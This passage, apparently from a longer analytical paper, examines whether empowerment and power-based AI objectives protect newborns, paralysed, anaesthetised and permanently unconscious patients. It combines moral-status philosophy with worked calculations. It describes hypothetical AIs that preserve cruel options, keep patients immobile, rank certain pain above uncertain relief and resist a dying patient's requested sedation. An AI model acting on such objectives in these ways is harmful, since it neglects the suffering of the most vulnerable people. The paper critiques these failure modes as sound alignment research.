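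MacCormick agrees with the will theory that adults should normally be able to waive or enforce their rights, because people are usually the best judges of their own good and should be free to decline it. But he calls these powers "ancillary" to rights, meaning that they help people benefit from rights they would have anyway. Empowerment could have the same place in an AI's objective. A person's options are valuable because they let the person look after interests that would matter even if the person had no options.

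The interest theory has its own weaknesses. It can imply too many rights. If the state pays Mary a benefit and she always spends it at the only grocer's in the area, the grocer also has an interest in the payment, but it would be odd to say that the grocer has a right to it. Kurki and other interest theorists have refined the theory to exclude such cases. A second weakness, more directly relevant to AI, is that somebody has to decide what is good for the patient and may be overbearing. MacCormick's own examples of children's rights include a right to discipline, which he admits children rarely see as a benefit. One of empowerment's main attractions was that it avoided such decisions.

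### Protection for someone else's sake

Kant thought that people have duties only to rational beings, so he needed another explanation of why it is wrong to be cruel to animals. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work fails in no duty to the dog, but damages the humane feelings he owes to other people. Philosophers call the duty not to shoot the dog an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but the man owes it to human beings.

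The standard complaint about Kant's reason for sparing the dog is that it protects people rather than the dog. Whether the dog should live then depends on a guess about psychology. If a man could be cruel to dogs and stay kind to people, Kant's reason would disappear, though the dog would suffer just as much. Some writers defend the protection of infants in the same way, for example by saying that babies who grow up without tenderness may mistreat us later. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral status grants that such reasons may be good ones, but they are not for the baby's sake. MacCormick gives the example of a farmer who feeds his turkeys well to fatten them for Christmas. The farmer has a reason to feed them, but nobody would say that this gives the turkeys a right to good food.

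An AI that keeps a paralysed woman alive to preserve her mother's options protects the daughter indirectly. In one respect this protection is weaker than Kant's indirect duty, which always forbids cruelty. Under the AI's objective, a way for the mother to hurt her daughter adds as many bits to the mother's empowerment as a way to comfort her.

Morphine works just as well when the doctor prescribes it to please the patient's mother, but the reason still matters. If the patient's protection depends on other people, she loses it when she has no one else or when they benefit from her suffering, which is when she needs it most. Some contractualists, who base morality on rules that people could agree to, try to make the protection firmer by arguing that nobody would accept rules that left their own children and relatives with too little protection. Philosophers still disagree about whether this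 gives us reasons to protect the children for their own sake.

### People who will never wake

A score of zero may be right for the permanently unconscious adult, because nothing can hurt or please someone who has irreversibly lost the capacity for experience. On Singer's view, nothing more can be done for that person's own sake, although the family's grief and the effect on other patients still matter.

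Hershenov disagrees. He argues that health is a condition of flourishing for any human, so even a human without a mind has an interest in it, and withholding an available cure would harm such a patient. A sceptic will say that harm requires somebody to whom it makes a difference. Hershenov's best evidence is that most of us would want to cure the patient for the patient's own sake, but a supporter of Singer can explain this by the good experiences the patient would have after the cure.

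Velleman's position lies between theirs. He thinks dignity depends on rationality, so a patient who has irreversibly lost all rationality has no dignity left for the illness to degrade. We may still owe some respect to what remains, as we do to a corpse. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that interests can outlast the ability to think about them. He was writing about people with dementia, but the idea also applies to someone who signed a statement asking doctors never to keep them alive in this state. Hershenov denies that such interests survive the destruction of the brain that formed them.

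An empowerment maximiser would ignore the signed statement, because the patient scores zero with or without the ventilator. Singer could accept that indifference as a judgement about the patient's experiences, but on Dworkin's view it ignores the one thing the patient still has a stake in. The diagnosis may also be wrong, since some patients whom doctors had classed as unconscious have followed instructions in a brain scanner. Even someone who fully agrees with Singer therefore has a good reason to give pain relief in doubtful cases, and that reason does not come from the empowerment score.

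### How large the error is on each view

The table shows what each view implies for the four patients and whether, on that view, their low scores are a serious error, a partial error or no error. The error is serious if the low score is wrong for at least three patients, and partial if it is wrong for only two.

| What status or rights depend on | Newborn | Paralysed adult | Anaesthetised adult | Permanently unconscious adult | Error |
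|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel (Singer) | Pain counts in full, killing is less serious | Full status | Full status | No present interests | Serious |
| Capacity or potential to reason | Full status | Full status | Full status | No status, or only respect for what remains | Serious |
| Belonging to a rational kind (Hershenov) | Full status | Full status | Full status | Full status | Serious |
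| Human relationships (Kittay) | Full status | Full status | Full status | Probably full status | Serious |
| Having goals | Counts if it has simple goals | Counts | Counts | Does not count, apart from earlier wishes | Serious |
| Capacity to reason, without potential | Lower status | Full status | Full status | No status | Partial |
| Control over duties (Hart in 1955), for rights only | No rights, but adults have duties | Has rights | Has rights | No rights | Partial |
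| Present power to affect the world | Almost no status | No status | No status | No status | None |

The partial errors are substantial. A philosopher who gives newborns a lower moral status because they cannot reason must still give full status to a paralysed adult who can reason. Hart in 1955 would have agreed that newborns have no rights, but he would have strongly objected to an AI that ignored them.

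Only the last view in the table makes the scores correct, and none of the philosophers in these debates holds it. Cannell's test for agents comes closest to that view, but he proposed it as a way for a machine to find agents and didn't argue that people without power don't matter. The scores do no moral harm if nobody uses them to decide whose interests count. For example, Salge and Polani suggest using empowerment to choose between equally good ways of doing a job.

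## Can a different choice of actions, sensors or time horizon fix it?

A designer can keep channel capacity as the measure and still choose the actions, sensors and time horizon used to compute it. Salge and Polani call the horizon the "central free parameter" of empowerment, and they treat the choice of sensors and actuators as another, less obvious one. Some of the zero scores in the hospital examples come from these choices, so different choices would raise them.

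| Repair | Change to max I(A; S) |
|---|---|
| Longer horizon | The number of steps n goes up, so later actions and later effects count |
| More actuators | A includes brain signals, shifts of attention or imagined movements |
| World state | S becomes the state of the whole world at the end of the horizon |
| Responsive others | A and S stay the same, but people or machines respond to A, so the outcomes of each action change |
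| Guardian's actions | A becomes what a guardian does, while S is still what the patient perceives |

### A longer horizon

Suppose a patient will be under anaesthetic for four hours and can then choose once an hour whether to press a call button. With a one-hour horizon, the patient's score is 0. With a twelve-hour horizon, the patient has eight choices after waking, which allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns, so the score can reach 8 bits.

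The score reaches 8 bits only if each pattern leaves a different trace that the patient can perceive at the end, because the original formula uses only the last sensor reading. If the nurse's help leaves no trace, only the last press counts and the score is 1 bit. Later versions remove this restriction. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy redefined empowerment in 2011 so that every reading along the way counts and the agent can react to what it perceives. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) also lets the designer choose the time intervals for actions and observations separately.

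A longer horizon helps people whose capacity will return, such as those who are asleep, under anaesthetic or in a coma from which they will wake. It also helps most infants. Over a twenty-year horizon, a newborn can score about as high as a young adult, so the AI has good reason to feed, vaccinate and protect the baby. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who learns an accurate model of cause and effect necessarily becomes more empowered, which would give the AI a reason to let the child explore as well.

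An AI with a long horizon would value a baby's comfort only for its effect on later capacity. In Anand's trial, premature babies who had heart surgery without fentanyl suffered more complications, so the AI would give the drug to prevent them. If the babies had recovered equally well without fentanyl, the AI would have had no reason to give it, and would have withheld it if it carried even a tiny risk to their later abilities, because the objective gives no weight to the pain itself.

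Heitzig and Potham give their AI a discount parameter that sets how much near-term power counts relative to far-term power, and a designer could add one to empowerment. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, the capacity a newborn will have at 18 keeps about 40% of its weight. At 20% a year, it keeps less than 2%. A designer who wants babies to matter because of their future capacity therefore needs a very low discount rate, but an AI with such a rate will also accept bad years now for modest gains in later ability.

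A longer horizon can lower a dying patient's empowerment. Someone with two days to live who can still do eight different things has 3 bits over the next hour, but 0 if the formula reads their sensors a week from now. Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment "collapses to zero with time until death". A designer can avoid this by adding up many short windows, which the definition of Abel and colleagues allows. That restores the 3 bits, but the total stays at 0 for a dying patient who already cannot act or for someone with permanent total paralysis, since every window adds 0.

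Very long time horizons also shrink the differences in score that guide the AI. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares where, over five steps, the score ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where the agent stood. Over 100 steps the agent could get from any square to any other, so every square would score log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because for beings who know everything and can do everything, no situation is better than any other. Similarly, if a hospital patient will recover fully either way, their score over several years would be much the same after a comfortable night as after a terrible one.

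The calculation grows too: with five actions at each step, 100 steps already allow about 10⁷⁰ sequences.

### More ways to act

Most work on empowerment treats bodily movements as the actions, but the formula doesn't require this. A covertly conscious patient who answers questions by imagining either tennis or a walk through a house has up to 1 bit of empowerment per answer, though only while a machine can tell the two apart and somebody responds.

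The need for a machine counts in the repair's favour, because an AI that knows about the possibility has a reason to fetch one, as it had for the patient who could use an eye-tracker.

An AI still has to find out which patients can change their brain signals deliberately. With a robot, an engineer can issue each command and record what follows. An AI cannot set a patient's thoughts, so it has to ask the patient to imagine something and then check whether the brain signal changes. This measures the link from the request to the signal rather than the link from the thought to the signal. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, most of the patients who could obviously follow commands or speak failed such a test. An AI that relied on these tests would therefore score many people who have something to say at 0.

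Counting every signal the body produces as an action makes the opposite mistake. A comatose patient's heart rate changes what the monitor shows and therefore what the nurses do. If the designer counts heart rate as an action and the nurses' behaviour as an outcome, the patient has several bits of empowerment without making any choices.

The list of actions should therefore contain only signals that the person controls, and the formula cannot be used to identify them. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) compare an infant whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee with an infant who kicks to avoid the tap. The two movements may look identical to an observer. Their test for control is whether the infant adapts the movement when circumstances change.

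In one study, 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months saw pictures with an object in each of two opposite corners, which varied from picture to picture. A plain surface then covered each picture, and an eye-tracker removed a small square of it wherever the infant looked. The infants directed their gaze towards the corners where the objects were hidden. This is good evidence of control, and better than the older experiments with mobiles, in which babies kicked more with both legs, not just the one attached to the ribbon. But the test depends on a response that researchers can see, so it cannot identify the voluntary signals of someone who has no visible response.

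At 3 or 4 months, before most of them can reach for objects, babies can shift their eyes to where they expect something to appear. Counting gaze as an action therefore raises young infants' empowerment scores. But a screen with four areas that each respond to a look gives a baby up to 2 bits per glance, whereas crying for milk gives at most 1 bit per feed. An AI maximising the baby's empowerment would have a strong reason to keep the baby in front of the screen.

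A designer could raise the empowerment score of a totally locked-in person without any machine by counting imagining as an action and the person's awareness of what they are imagining as a sensor reading. Someone who can choose between imagining tennis, a house, a song or nothing would then have 2 bits of empowerment. This is a real kind of control, and very likely one that matters to the person.

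However, the 2 bits hardly depend on what the AI does. Salge and colleagues describe the same problem in an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions looks different to the agent whatever happens outside, so its score is equally high everywhere. The AI would have a reason to relieve the patient's pain only if the pain were bad enough to stop them from choosing what to imagine. It would also oppose sedation, as it does for patients who can move. People in a deep coma gain nothing, since they don't choose what to imagine.

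### Counting the state of the world

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) represents the sensor as a matrix C that picks out which parts of the future count. If C is the identity matrix, every part of the future state of the modelled world counts, whether or not the person perceives it. Cannell prefers to use the world's state because an agent that maximises control over its own senses can succeed by perceiving its own actions clearly while changing almost nothing. For example, it can look in a mirror, or in a text-based world run a command that repeats whatever it types.

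This change helps people who can act but cannot perceive the results. A patient who can tense a muscle to operate a switch, but cannot see, hear or feel what the switch does, goes from 0 bits of empowerment to 1. The change also helps dying people who care about what happens after their death. Someone who spends their last afternoon deciding who gets the house affects the world a year later, when they can no longer perceive anything.

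It does not help anyone whose actions have no effect. Shah and colleagues approximate empowerment (up to a change of units) as

½ ln det(C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + Z) − ½ ln det(Z),

where F holds the effect of each action on each part of the future state, Σ describes the range of actions the formula tries out, and Z is the noise. For a person with total paralysis, F contains nothing but zeros. The first term is then the same as the second, and the score is 0 for every possible C.

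Cannell comes close to this problem when he discusses how an AI should model itself. An AI that assumes its output always reaches the world would overrate its power in futures where somebody has unplugged the wire that carries it, so he wants the AI to learn a realistic idea of its own physical influence. If it models paralysed people just as realistically, it will recognise that their intended actions don't reach the world either, and correctly give them an empowerment score of 0.

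A designer could also narrow the sensor. Salge and Polani observe that an agent whose sensors register only its position will care only about mobility, while an agent that can see may also care about the views it can reach. In the same way, the choice of human sensors decides which human abilities a robot protects. A designer could therefore make the patient's pain the only sensor reading that counts.

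Some hospital pumps give a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. If pressing it reliably ends the pain and not pressing it lets the pain continue, the patient scores 1 bit on the pain-only measure. An AI using this measure would install such pumps, and many patients would be grateful. But if a nurse kept the patient free of pain all the time, the patient's choices would no longer affect the pain, and the score would fall to 0. A patient who cannot press the button scores 0 with or without pain relief.

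### A baby who cries and a carer who answers

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment equals the plasticity of its environment, a measure of how much the environment's responses depend on what the agent does. If the environment doesn't respond to an agent, the agent has zero empowerment, however capable it is. A helpless person's empowerment can therefore rise a great deal if other people respond to them. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) makes this point about infants, whose ability to change the world grows when an attentive caregiver responds to their coos, cries, reaches and points.

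Suppose an hour is divided into six ten-minute slots, and a baby either cries or does not in each one, giving 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. If a carer comes whenever the baby cries and at no other time, and the baby can tell whether someone came, the baby's empowerment is log₂ 64 = 6 bits an hour. No carer can raise this number, because six yes-or-no actions cannot carry more than 6 bits.

| Carer | Comes if the baby cries | Comes if it does not | Bits an hour |
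|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every cry and never comes otherwise | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Misses some cries and sometimes comes unasked | 90% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Answers every cry and also checks in half the quiet slots | 100% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Comes in every slot, whatever the baby does | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never comes | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last two carers get the same score because in both cases crying makes no difference to what happens next. One notices when the baby is getting hungry, cold or lonely and deals with it before any crying starts, while the other has abandoned the baby. If an AI that maximised the baby's empowerment over the hour could advise the attentive carer, it would tell her to wait until the baby cried before feeding it.

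A well-fed baby whose cries reliably bring a song or a cuddle has all 6 bits of empowerment, and so does a hungry baby whose cries bring milk. A defender could rightly point out that a parent can therefore feed the baby early without lowering its score, as most good parents do in some form. But since the scores are equal, maximizing empowerment is no reason to prefer the arrangement without the hunger.

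The 6 bits are also an overestimate for a newborn. The formula counts all 64 patterns as available to the baby, as if it chose when to cry. A very young baby probably cries because it is uncomfortable and has little control over it. By the standard that Bednarski and colleagues apply to kicking, its cry may be closer to a reflex than to an action, and a list of strictly voluntary actions would leave it out. The baby's empowerment would then be near 0 again, no matter how well its parents listened.

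Parents do treat cries as signals that need an immediate response. *The Origin of Protoconversation* reports that 66% of caregivers' spoken responses to cries began before the cry ended, whereas 71% of their responses to speech-like sounds began after the sound ended. *Longitudinal Study of Maternal Beliefs About Infant Crying During the Postpartum Period* summarises early attachment research, which found that babies cried more often as the number of ignored crying episodes rose. The link could run in either direction, since a baby that cries a lot gives its parents more episodes to ignore.

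Babies also seem to notice when their influence disappears. After researchers disconnect the mobile from a baby's leg, the baby kicks more for a while. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, reproduce this burst with a model that searches for causes and tests its guesses when an expectation fails. Bednarski and colleagues think it could just be frustration. On either account, a carer who made crying pointless might deprive the baby of something, so there is some basis for giving her a lower score. The score is still wrong because it counts the lost influence but not the hunger and cold she prevented.

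The same fix helps adults with small but reliable signals. A nurse who learns what a patient's blinks mean and acts on them can give that patient more options than most devices can. The fix leaves out anyone who cannot produce a signal that others can respond to.

### Counting the guardian's actions

If a patient has no actions to count, a designer might count those of a guardian, such as a parent or a nurse. The input A becomes the guardian's actions, and the output remains what the patient perceives. Unlike the other repairs, this one gives a positive score to a paralysed adult who can feel, and the score changes with what happens around her. If her guardian can hold her hand, play music, open a window or read aloud, and she can tell these four actions apart, the channel carries 2 bits.

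Cruel options count as much as kind ones, as they did for the robot at the bedside. If the guardian could also pinch her, shout at her, leave her in the cold or shine a light in her eyes, the channel would carry 3 bits, so an AI maximising this score would tend not to take those options away. The simulated companion in the game that Salge and Polani describe had this kind of influence over the player, including the ability to block and shoot them.

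The score is also highest for patients who are least able to defend themselves. Suppose the guardian can either touch a patient's hand or leave it alone. If the patient cannot move, the guardian has 1 bit of influence over what she feels. If she can move a little and pulls her hand away half the time, the influence falls to about 0.32 bits. An AI that maximised this influence would therefore have a reason to keep the patient still.

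Shah and colleagues distinguish maximising another agent's own empowerment, as their "altruistic" agent does, from maximising one's influence over that agent. The two objectives may often lead to similar actions between two healthy people, such as staying close and responding, but they diverge for a paralysed patient, because her own empowerment is 0 while the guardian's influence over her is as high as it can be.

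In the same study, two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but a dominance hierarchy developed when one was stronger. This is a warning against letting the stronger party maximise its own empowerment, since a guardian and a patient who cannot move are about as unequal in strength as two people can be. However, a result from pendulums is only weak evidence about nurses.

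A designer could restrict the guardian's list to kind actions. The AI would then have no reason to preserve cruel options, but the designer would have to decide which actions are kind before calculating empowerment. That decision, rather than the empowerment calculation, would protect the patient. Surrogates already make similar judgements for patients who cannot speak for themselves.

The other four repairs keep the patient's own actions as the input, so they work when the patient has a voluntary signal now or will have one within the time horizon. They would do a lot for a surgical patient, a growing child, a covertly conscious man with a working implant, or a woman who can blink at an attentive nurse. But if a person feels pain and will never be able to signal, their score stays at zero unless private thoughts count as actions. If they do count, relieving the pain doesn't change the score,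 provided the person can still concentrate while in pain.

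## Can weights or priority for the least powerful fix it?

A designer can also leave each person's score as it is and change how the AI combines the scores. A plain sum counts every bit the same, so it does little to protect people who have few. Weights, percentages and priority for the least powerful all change that. They do a lot for patients who can act a little, but nothing for someone whose score never changes.

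Suppose the AI rates each situation by a total F(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ), where E₁ to Eₙ are the empowerment scores of n people and F is any rule for combining them. A completely paralysed woman in pain scores 0 bits with or without morphine. If nobody else's score changes either, the total is the same in both cases, whether F adds the scores, multiplies them or takes the lowest. The AI can prefer the morphine only if the total also depends on something other than the scores.

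In a real hospital the total would count slightly against the morphine, because fetching it takes up five minutes of a nurse's time.

### Weights and percentages

The simplest change is to multiply each person's score by a weight for their moral status, so that T = Σ w × E. This could help a newborn. If a newborn's weight is ten times an adult's, making sure that crying brings a response counts for as much as giving an adult ten extra bits. The paralysed woman's score is zero, so a weight of 1,000 still gives 1,000 × 0 = 0, and a weight that rose with her pain would also give zero.

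*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tried equal weights in a simulation with two people. An assistant on a five-by-five grid moved boxes to help one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, went about its own errands. When the assistant maximised only the user's empowerment, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

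Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, using 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, so somebody has to choose the weights. No weight would have given the assistant a reason to free a trapped bystander who could not walk away even if freed.

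Another option is to turn each score into a percentage of the most that the person could have. Suppose a patient with one working muscle can reach at most 1 bit, and a surgeon can reach 10. Giving the patient a switch takes him from 0 to 100%, while an extra bit for the surgeon adds 10 percentage points. In plain bits, the two improvements would tie. For the paralysed woman, whose maximum is zero, the percentage is 0 ÷ 0. The designer can give that any value, but it will be the same with and without morphine. Dividing every score by a typical adult's maximum instead gives her 0 ÷ 10 = 0, and it leaves the AI's preferences unchanged because everyone's score is divided by the same number.

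The most extreme kind of priority is to maximise the lowest score in the building. Once one patient is permanently at zero, the lowest score is zero whatever the AI does, so the AI no longer has a reason to help anybody, including the man who needs the switch. Breaking ties by the next-lowest score gives the AI a reason to help him again, but the woman still gets nothing.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

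The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Heitzig and Potham, who published one version in 2025 and a revised one in August 2026. They replace empowerment with individual power and then combine people's individual power in a way that strongly favours those who have least. The revised version by Heitzig and Potham has four steps:

1. **Capability.** A goal g is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the window is open. C(s, g) is 1 if the goal already holds in situation s. Otherwise it is γ_h times the expected capability one step later, or 0 if the simulation has ended. This is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would reach the goal if they were trying to. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they want something, but it doesn't need to know what they actually want.
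2. **Individual power.** I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.
3. **Power of the population.** P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over all people.
4. **Long-term power.** L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^u × 2^(−η × P_u))^ρ], where P_u is the population's power u steps from now, the sum runs over all future steps, and E averages over the ways the future could go.

The parameter ζ, which must be above 1, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can reach for certain count as 2, while four goals that the person can reach only half the time count as 4 × ¼ = 1. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI favours the least powerful. In the last step, η favours steady power over power that comes and goes, ρ penalises uncertainty, and γ_r sets how much the near future counts relative to the distant future. The AI chooses each action with a probability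 that rises with L, and a seventh parameter, β_r, sets how sharply it rises. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid having the AI always take the action with the highest L, because their measure will almost certainly miss something that matters about power.

They justify their formulas for individual power and the population's power by listing properties that each measure should have, called axioms, and proving that no other formula has them all, apart from the choice of unit. Individual power should not depend on what the goals are called (neutrality), should not change when someone adds an unreachable goal to the list, and should add up across two unconnected situations. The population's power should depend only on each person's individual power (individualism) and should rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one.

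Coverage further requires that every possible state of the world belong to at least one goal. The present state therefore always belongs to a goal the person has already reached, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement, so a person with no reachable goals scores minus infinity. In the population formula, one such person would make the total minus infinity, whatever the AI did for anyone else.

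### Protecting someone's last choice

In the third formula, the sum inside the logarithm, Σ 2^(−ξ × I), measures how disempowered everyone is, and the AI tries to make it small. If ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals to the sum.

| Effective number of goals | Individual power | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.125 |
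| 32 | 5 bits | 0.031 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.001 |

In the hospital example, giving the patient an eye-tracker with 32 choices reduces the sum by 0.97, and doubling the surgeon's options from 8 to 16 reduces it by 0.06. The eye-tracker is about 15 times as valuable as the surgeon's extra options, compared with 5 times under a plain sum of bits.

The formula also protects people from losing the little power they have. By a corollary in the 2026 version, no increase in power for k other people who start with 1 bit each can offset one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person for ξ = 1, three for ξ = 2, and 1,023 for ξ = 10.

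The case ξ = 1 shows the limit. Three people with 1 bit each add 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person adds 1, so the other two must together add less than 0.5 to make up for it, which happens once each has more than four effective goals. The protection is much stronger when the gains go to people who are already powerful. Someone with 10 bits adds only about 0.001 to the sum, so the AI would need more than 512 such people, all gaining enormously, to justify taking away one patient's last choice.

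Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in the 2025 version and connected it to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. In the 2026 version they concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme. It seems about right for patients with very little capacity to act.

### Other gains for people who can act a little

Individual power also improves on empowerment by taking account of what people might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case where a robot must choose between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals. One has seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, and the other gives the person direct control over all four. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the direct controls only 3.7, so an empowerment maximiser chooses the switches. Measured by individual power, the direct controls provide 2 bits, while the switches leave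 every goal out of reach. An AI using individual power would therefore have a reason to fill an eye-tracker's menu with items that serve the patient's possible goals.

The measure also allows for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks one of two options but chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for each option is 0.89, with a discount of 1% per step. If the robot asks for one confirmation, capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask. Heitzig and Potham treat the mistakes as the person's own, but an eye-tracker that misreads one glance in ten has the same effect.

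The 2025 version also includes a test of the objective in simulation. A human stood behind a locked door, and a robot was free to fetch the key. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulated world was small and had only one human, and fetching the key served the objective only because that human could walk.

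The same condition applies to how the AI shares resources. Heitzig and Potham show that it splits money equally between two people if an extra pound would give either of them the same number of bits of power. If one of the two is a patient whose power stays at zero however much money she has, her term in the sum is always 1, and the AI gives everything to the other person.

The protection against losing power is also hard to switch off when someone has good reason to give up power. In one of the 2025 examples, the robot decides whether to hand a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person has 100 effective goals while awake and only one, staying alive, in a coma. With ξ × η = 1 and a 1% discount per step, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million at each step. That is reassuring for a healthy person, but the same formula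 applies to a dying patient who wants deep sedation, and it has no term for suffering. If pain and weakness had reduced the patient to two effective goals, the limit would rise only to about 1 in 300, still far below the chance that someone who keeps asking for sedation would take it.

### A patient who can choose nothing

Suppose a patient is awake but cannot influence anything, and in an hour she will be either comfortable or in pain. Let ζ = 2, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, and ignore discounting. The list of goals contains the present state, being comfortable in an hour, and being in pain in an hour. Pain is on the list because the measure is meant to cover whatever a human might want, so the painful state must belong to some goal.

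The AI estimates how likely she would be to reach each goal if she were trying to. Since her trying makes no difference, her capability for comfort is the probability that she will be comfortable, and her capability for pain is the probability that she will be in pain.

| Her next hour | Sum over goals | Individual power | Without counting the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain comfort | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
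| Certain pain | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% comfort, 10% pain | 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82 | 0.86 bits | −0.29 bits |
| 50% comfort, 50% pain | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 0.58 bits | −1 bit |

The last column follows the 2025 version, which counts only the possible outcomes. The numbers differ, but the order is the same. Certain pain ties with certain comfort, and both rank above any uncertainty between them.

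Empowerment gave this patient zero in every row, so her pain made no difference to her score. Her individual power can be higher if she stays in pain. Suppose she will stay in pain unless the AI gives her a drug that works nine times out of ten. She scores 1 bit without the drug, because her pain is then certain, and 0.86 bits with it, so the AI counts the drug as a loss. Priority for the least powerful makes this worse, because it gives her losses more weight than other people's. With ξ = 1, the drug adds 0.049 to the sum that the AI minimises. Doubling someone else's effective goals from 16 to 32 subtracts only 0.031, so the AI would give up that improvement to keep her pain predictable.

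If a patient is comfortable with probability p, the sum over goals is 1 + p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½. An AI that increased this sum in small steps would move a patient who was comfortable more than half the time towards constant comfort, and one who was comfortable less than half the time towards constant pain.

Longer periods widen the gap. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham offer a variant that treats every possible state as a goal, so nobody has to list the goals. For someone with no influence, the sum at each step is 1 plus the total of the sums for the possible next states, each multiplied by the square of that state's probability. If the next ten hours are certain to be painful, the sum grows by 1 each hour and reaches 11, or about 3.5 bits. If each hour is equally likely to be comfortable or painful, the sum approaches 2, so the score never exceeds 1 bit. Ten hours of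 unbroken pain therefore score far higher than ten hours with pain about half the time.

When the outcome is random and the person cannot affect it, Heitzig and Potham suggest describing her as powerless and "nature" as all-powerful. They want such a situation to score as far below zero as full control scores above it, which is one of their arguments for ζ = 2. This makes sense for people who can act, because they need a predictable world to carry out their plans. Predictability has some value for patients too, and many would rather know when the next painful procedure is coming, but hardly anyone would accept guaranteed pain in exchange for predictability.

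### Why it does not matter which goals are within reach

The tie between comfort and pain comes from the neutrality axiom, under which individual power depends only on how many goals the person can reach and how reliably. If comfort and pain swap places on the list, the score stays the same. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for mutual information.)

Neutrality is a reasonable rule for an AI that doesn't know what somebody wants. If a woman can reliably choose between tea and coffee, she has 1 bit of power, and the AI doesn't need to know which she prefers because she will choose for herself. Even if the choice is between comfort and pain, neutrality does little harm, since she will choose comfort. When she cannot choose, the AI or a nurse has to choose for her, and the measure doesn't help them judge which outcome is better for her. Heitzig and Potham designed it to measure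 power, so this is not a flaw in the measurement.

A designer could try to get around neutrality through the list of goals. Suppose the list includes comfort and a catch-all goal that every state satisfies, but not pain as a separate goal. This meets the coverage requirement, and guaranteed comfort now scores above guaranteed pain. However, the designer has then decided in advance that comfort is worth reaching and pain is not. Replacing neutrality with a model of people's actual goals would require similar knowledge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals. Making every state a goal removes the list, and with it the designer's only way to favour comfort.

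In the population formula, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, rather than the 0 she would add to a plain sum, so a weight that rose with her pain would give the AI a reason to relieve it. But that weight would have to come from a measurement of her pain, because her power doesn't show how much pain she is in.

### Who stays in the sum

Every term 2^(−ξ × I) is positive, so adding a person with finite power makes the sum larger and P lower. Heitzig and Potham build this in through an axiom they call disempowerment focus, which says that adding an all-powerful person would leave P unchanged. A birth therefore lowers P, and a newborn with 1 bit of power lowers it far more than a new neighbour with 10 bits.

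How the objective counts people who die then matters a great deal. Suppose a ward has one patient at 0 bits and two nurses at 3 bits each, and let ξ = 1. The sum is 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so P = −0.32. If the patient dies and the AI removes her from the sum, only 0.25 remains and P rises to 2. No amount of help for her could have raised P more than that. If everyone dies and is removed, the sum is zero and P is infinite.

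The formulas run over a fixed set of humans, which implies that people stay in the sum after they die. This removes the reward for a patient's death but gives the AI no reason to keep her alive for her own sake. Under coverage, the state where she is dead must also belong to some goal. If every state counts as its own goal, certain death scores 1 bit over the next hour, the same as certain comfort or certain pain. If she will never regain any capacity, a treatment with a 50% chance of saving her life would score 0.58 bits, less than the 1 bit for letting her die.

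Including a patient who will always be at 0 bits also weakens the AI's motive to help other people. Suppose the AI can double a surgeon's effective goals from 8 to 16. P rises by a full bit if the surgeon is the only person in the sum, but by only 0.08 bits if the patient is included. The AI chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best one, so the smaller gain makes it less likely to help the surgeon. With β_r = 5 (the value in the 2025 simulation), η and ρ set to 1, and one step of lookahead, the odds that it helps fall from 32:1 to about 1.3:1. A larger β_r would restore the odds, but so would removing the patient from the sum, and a hospital whose AI often failed to help the staff might be tempted to remove her.

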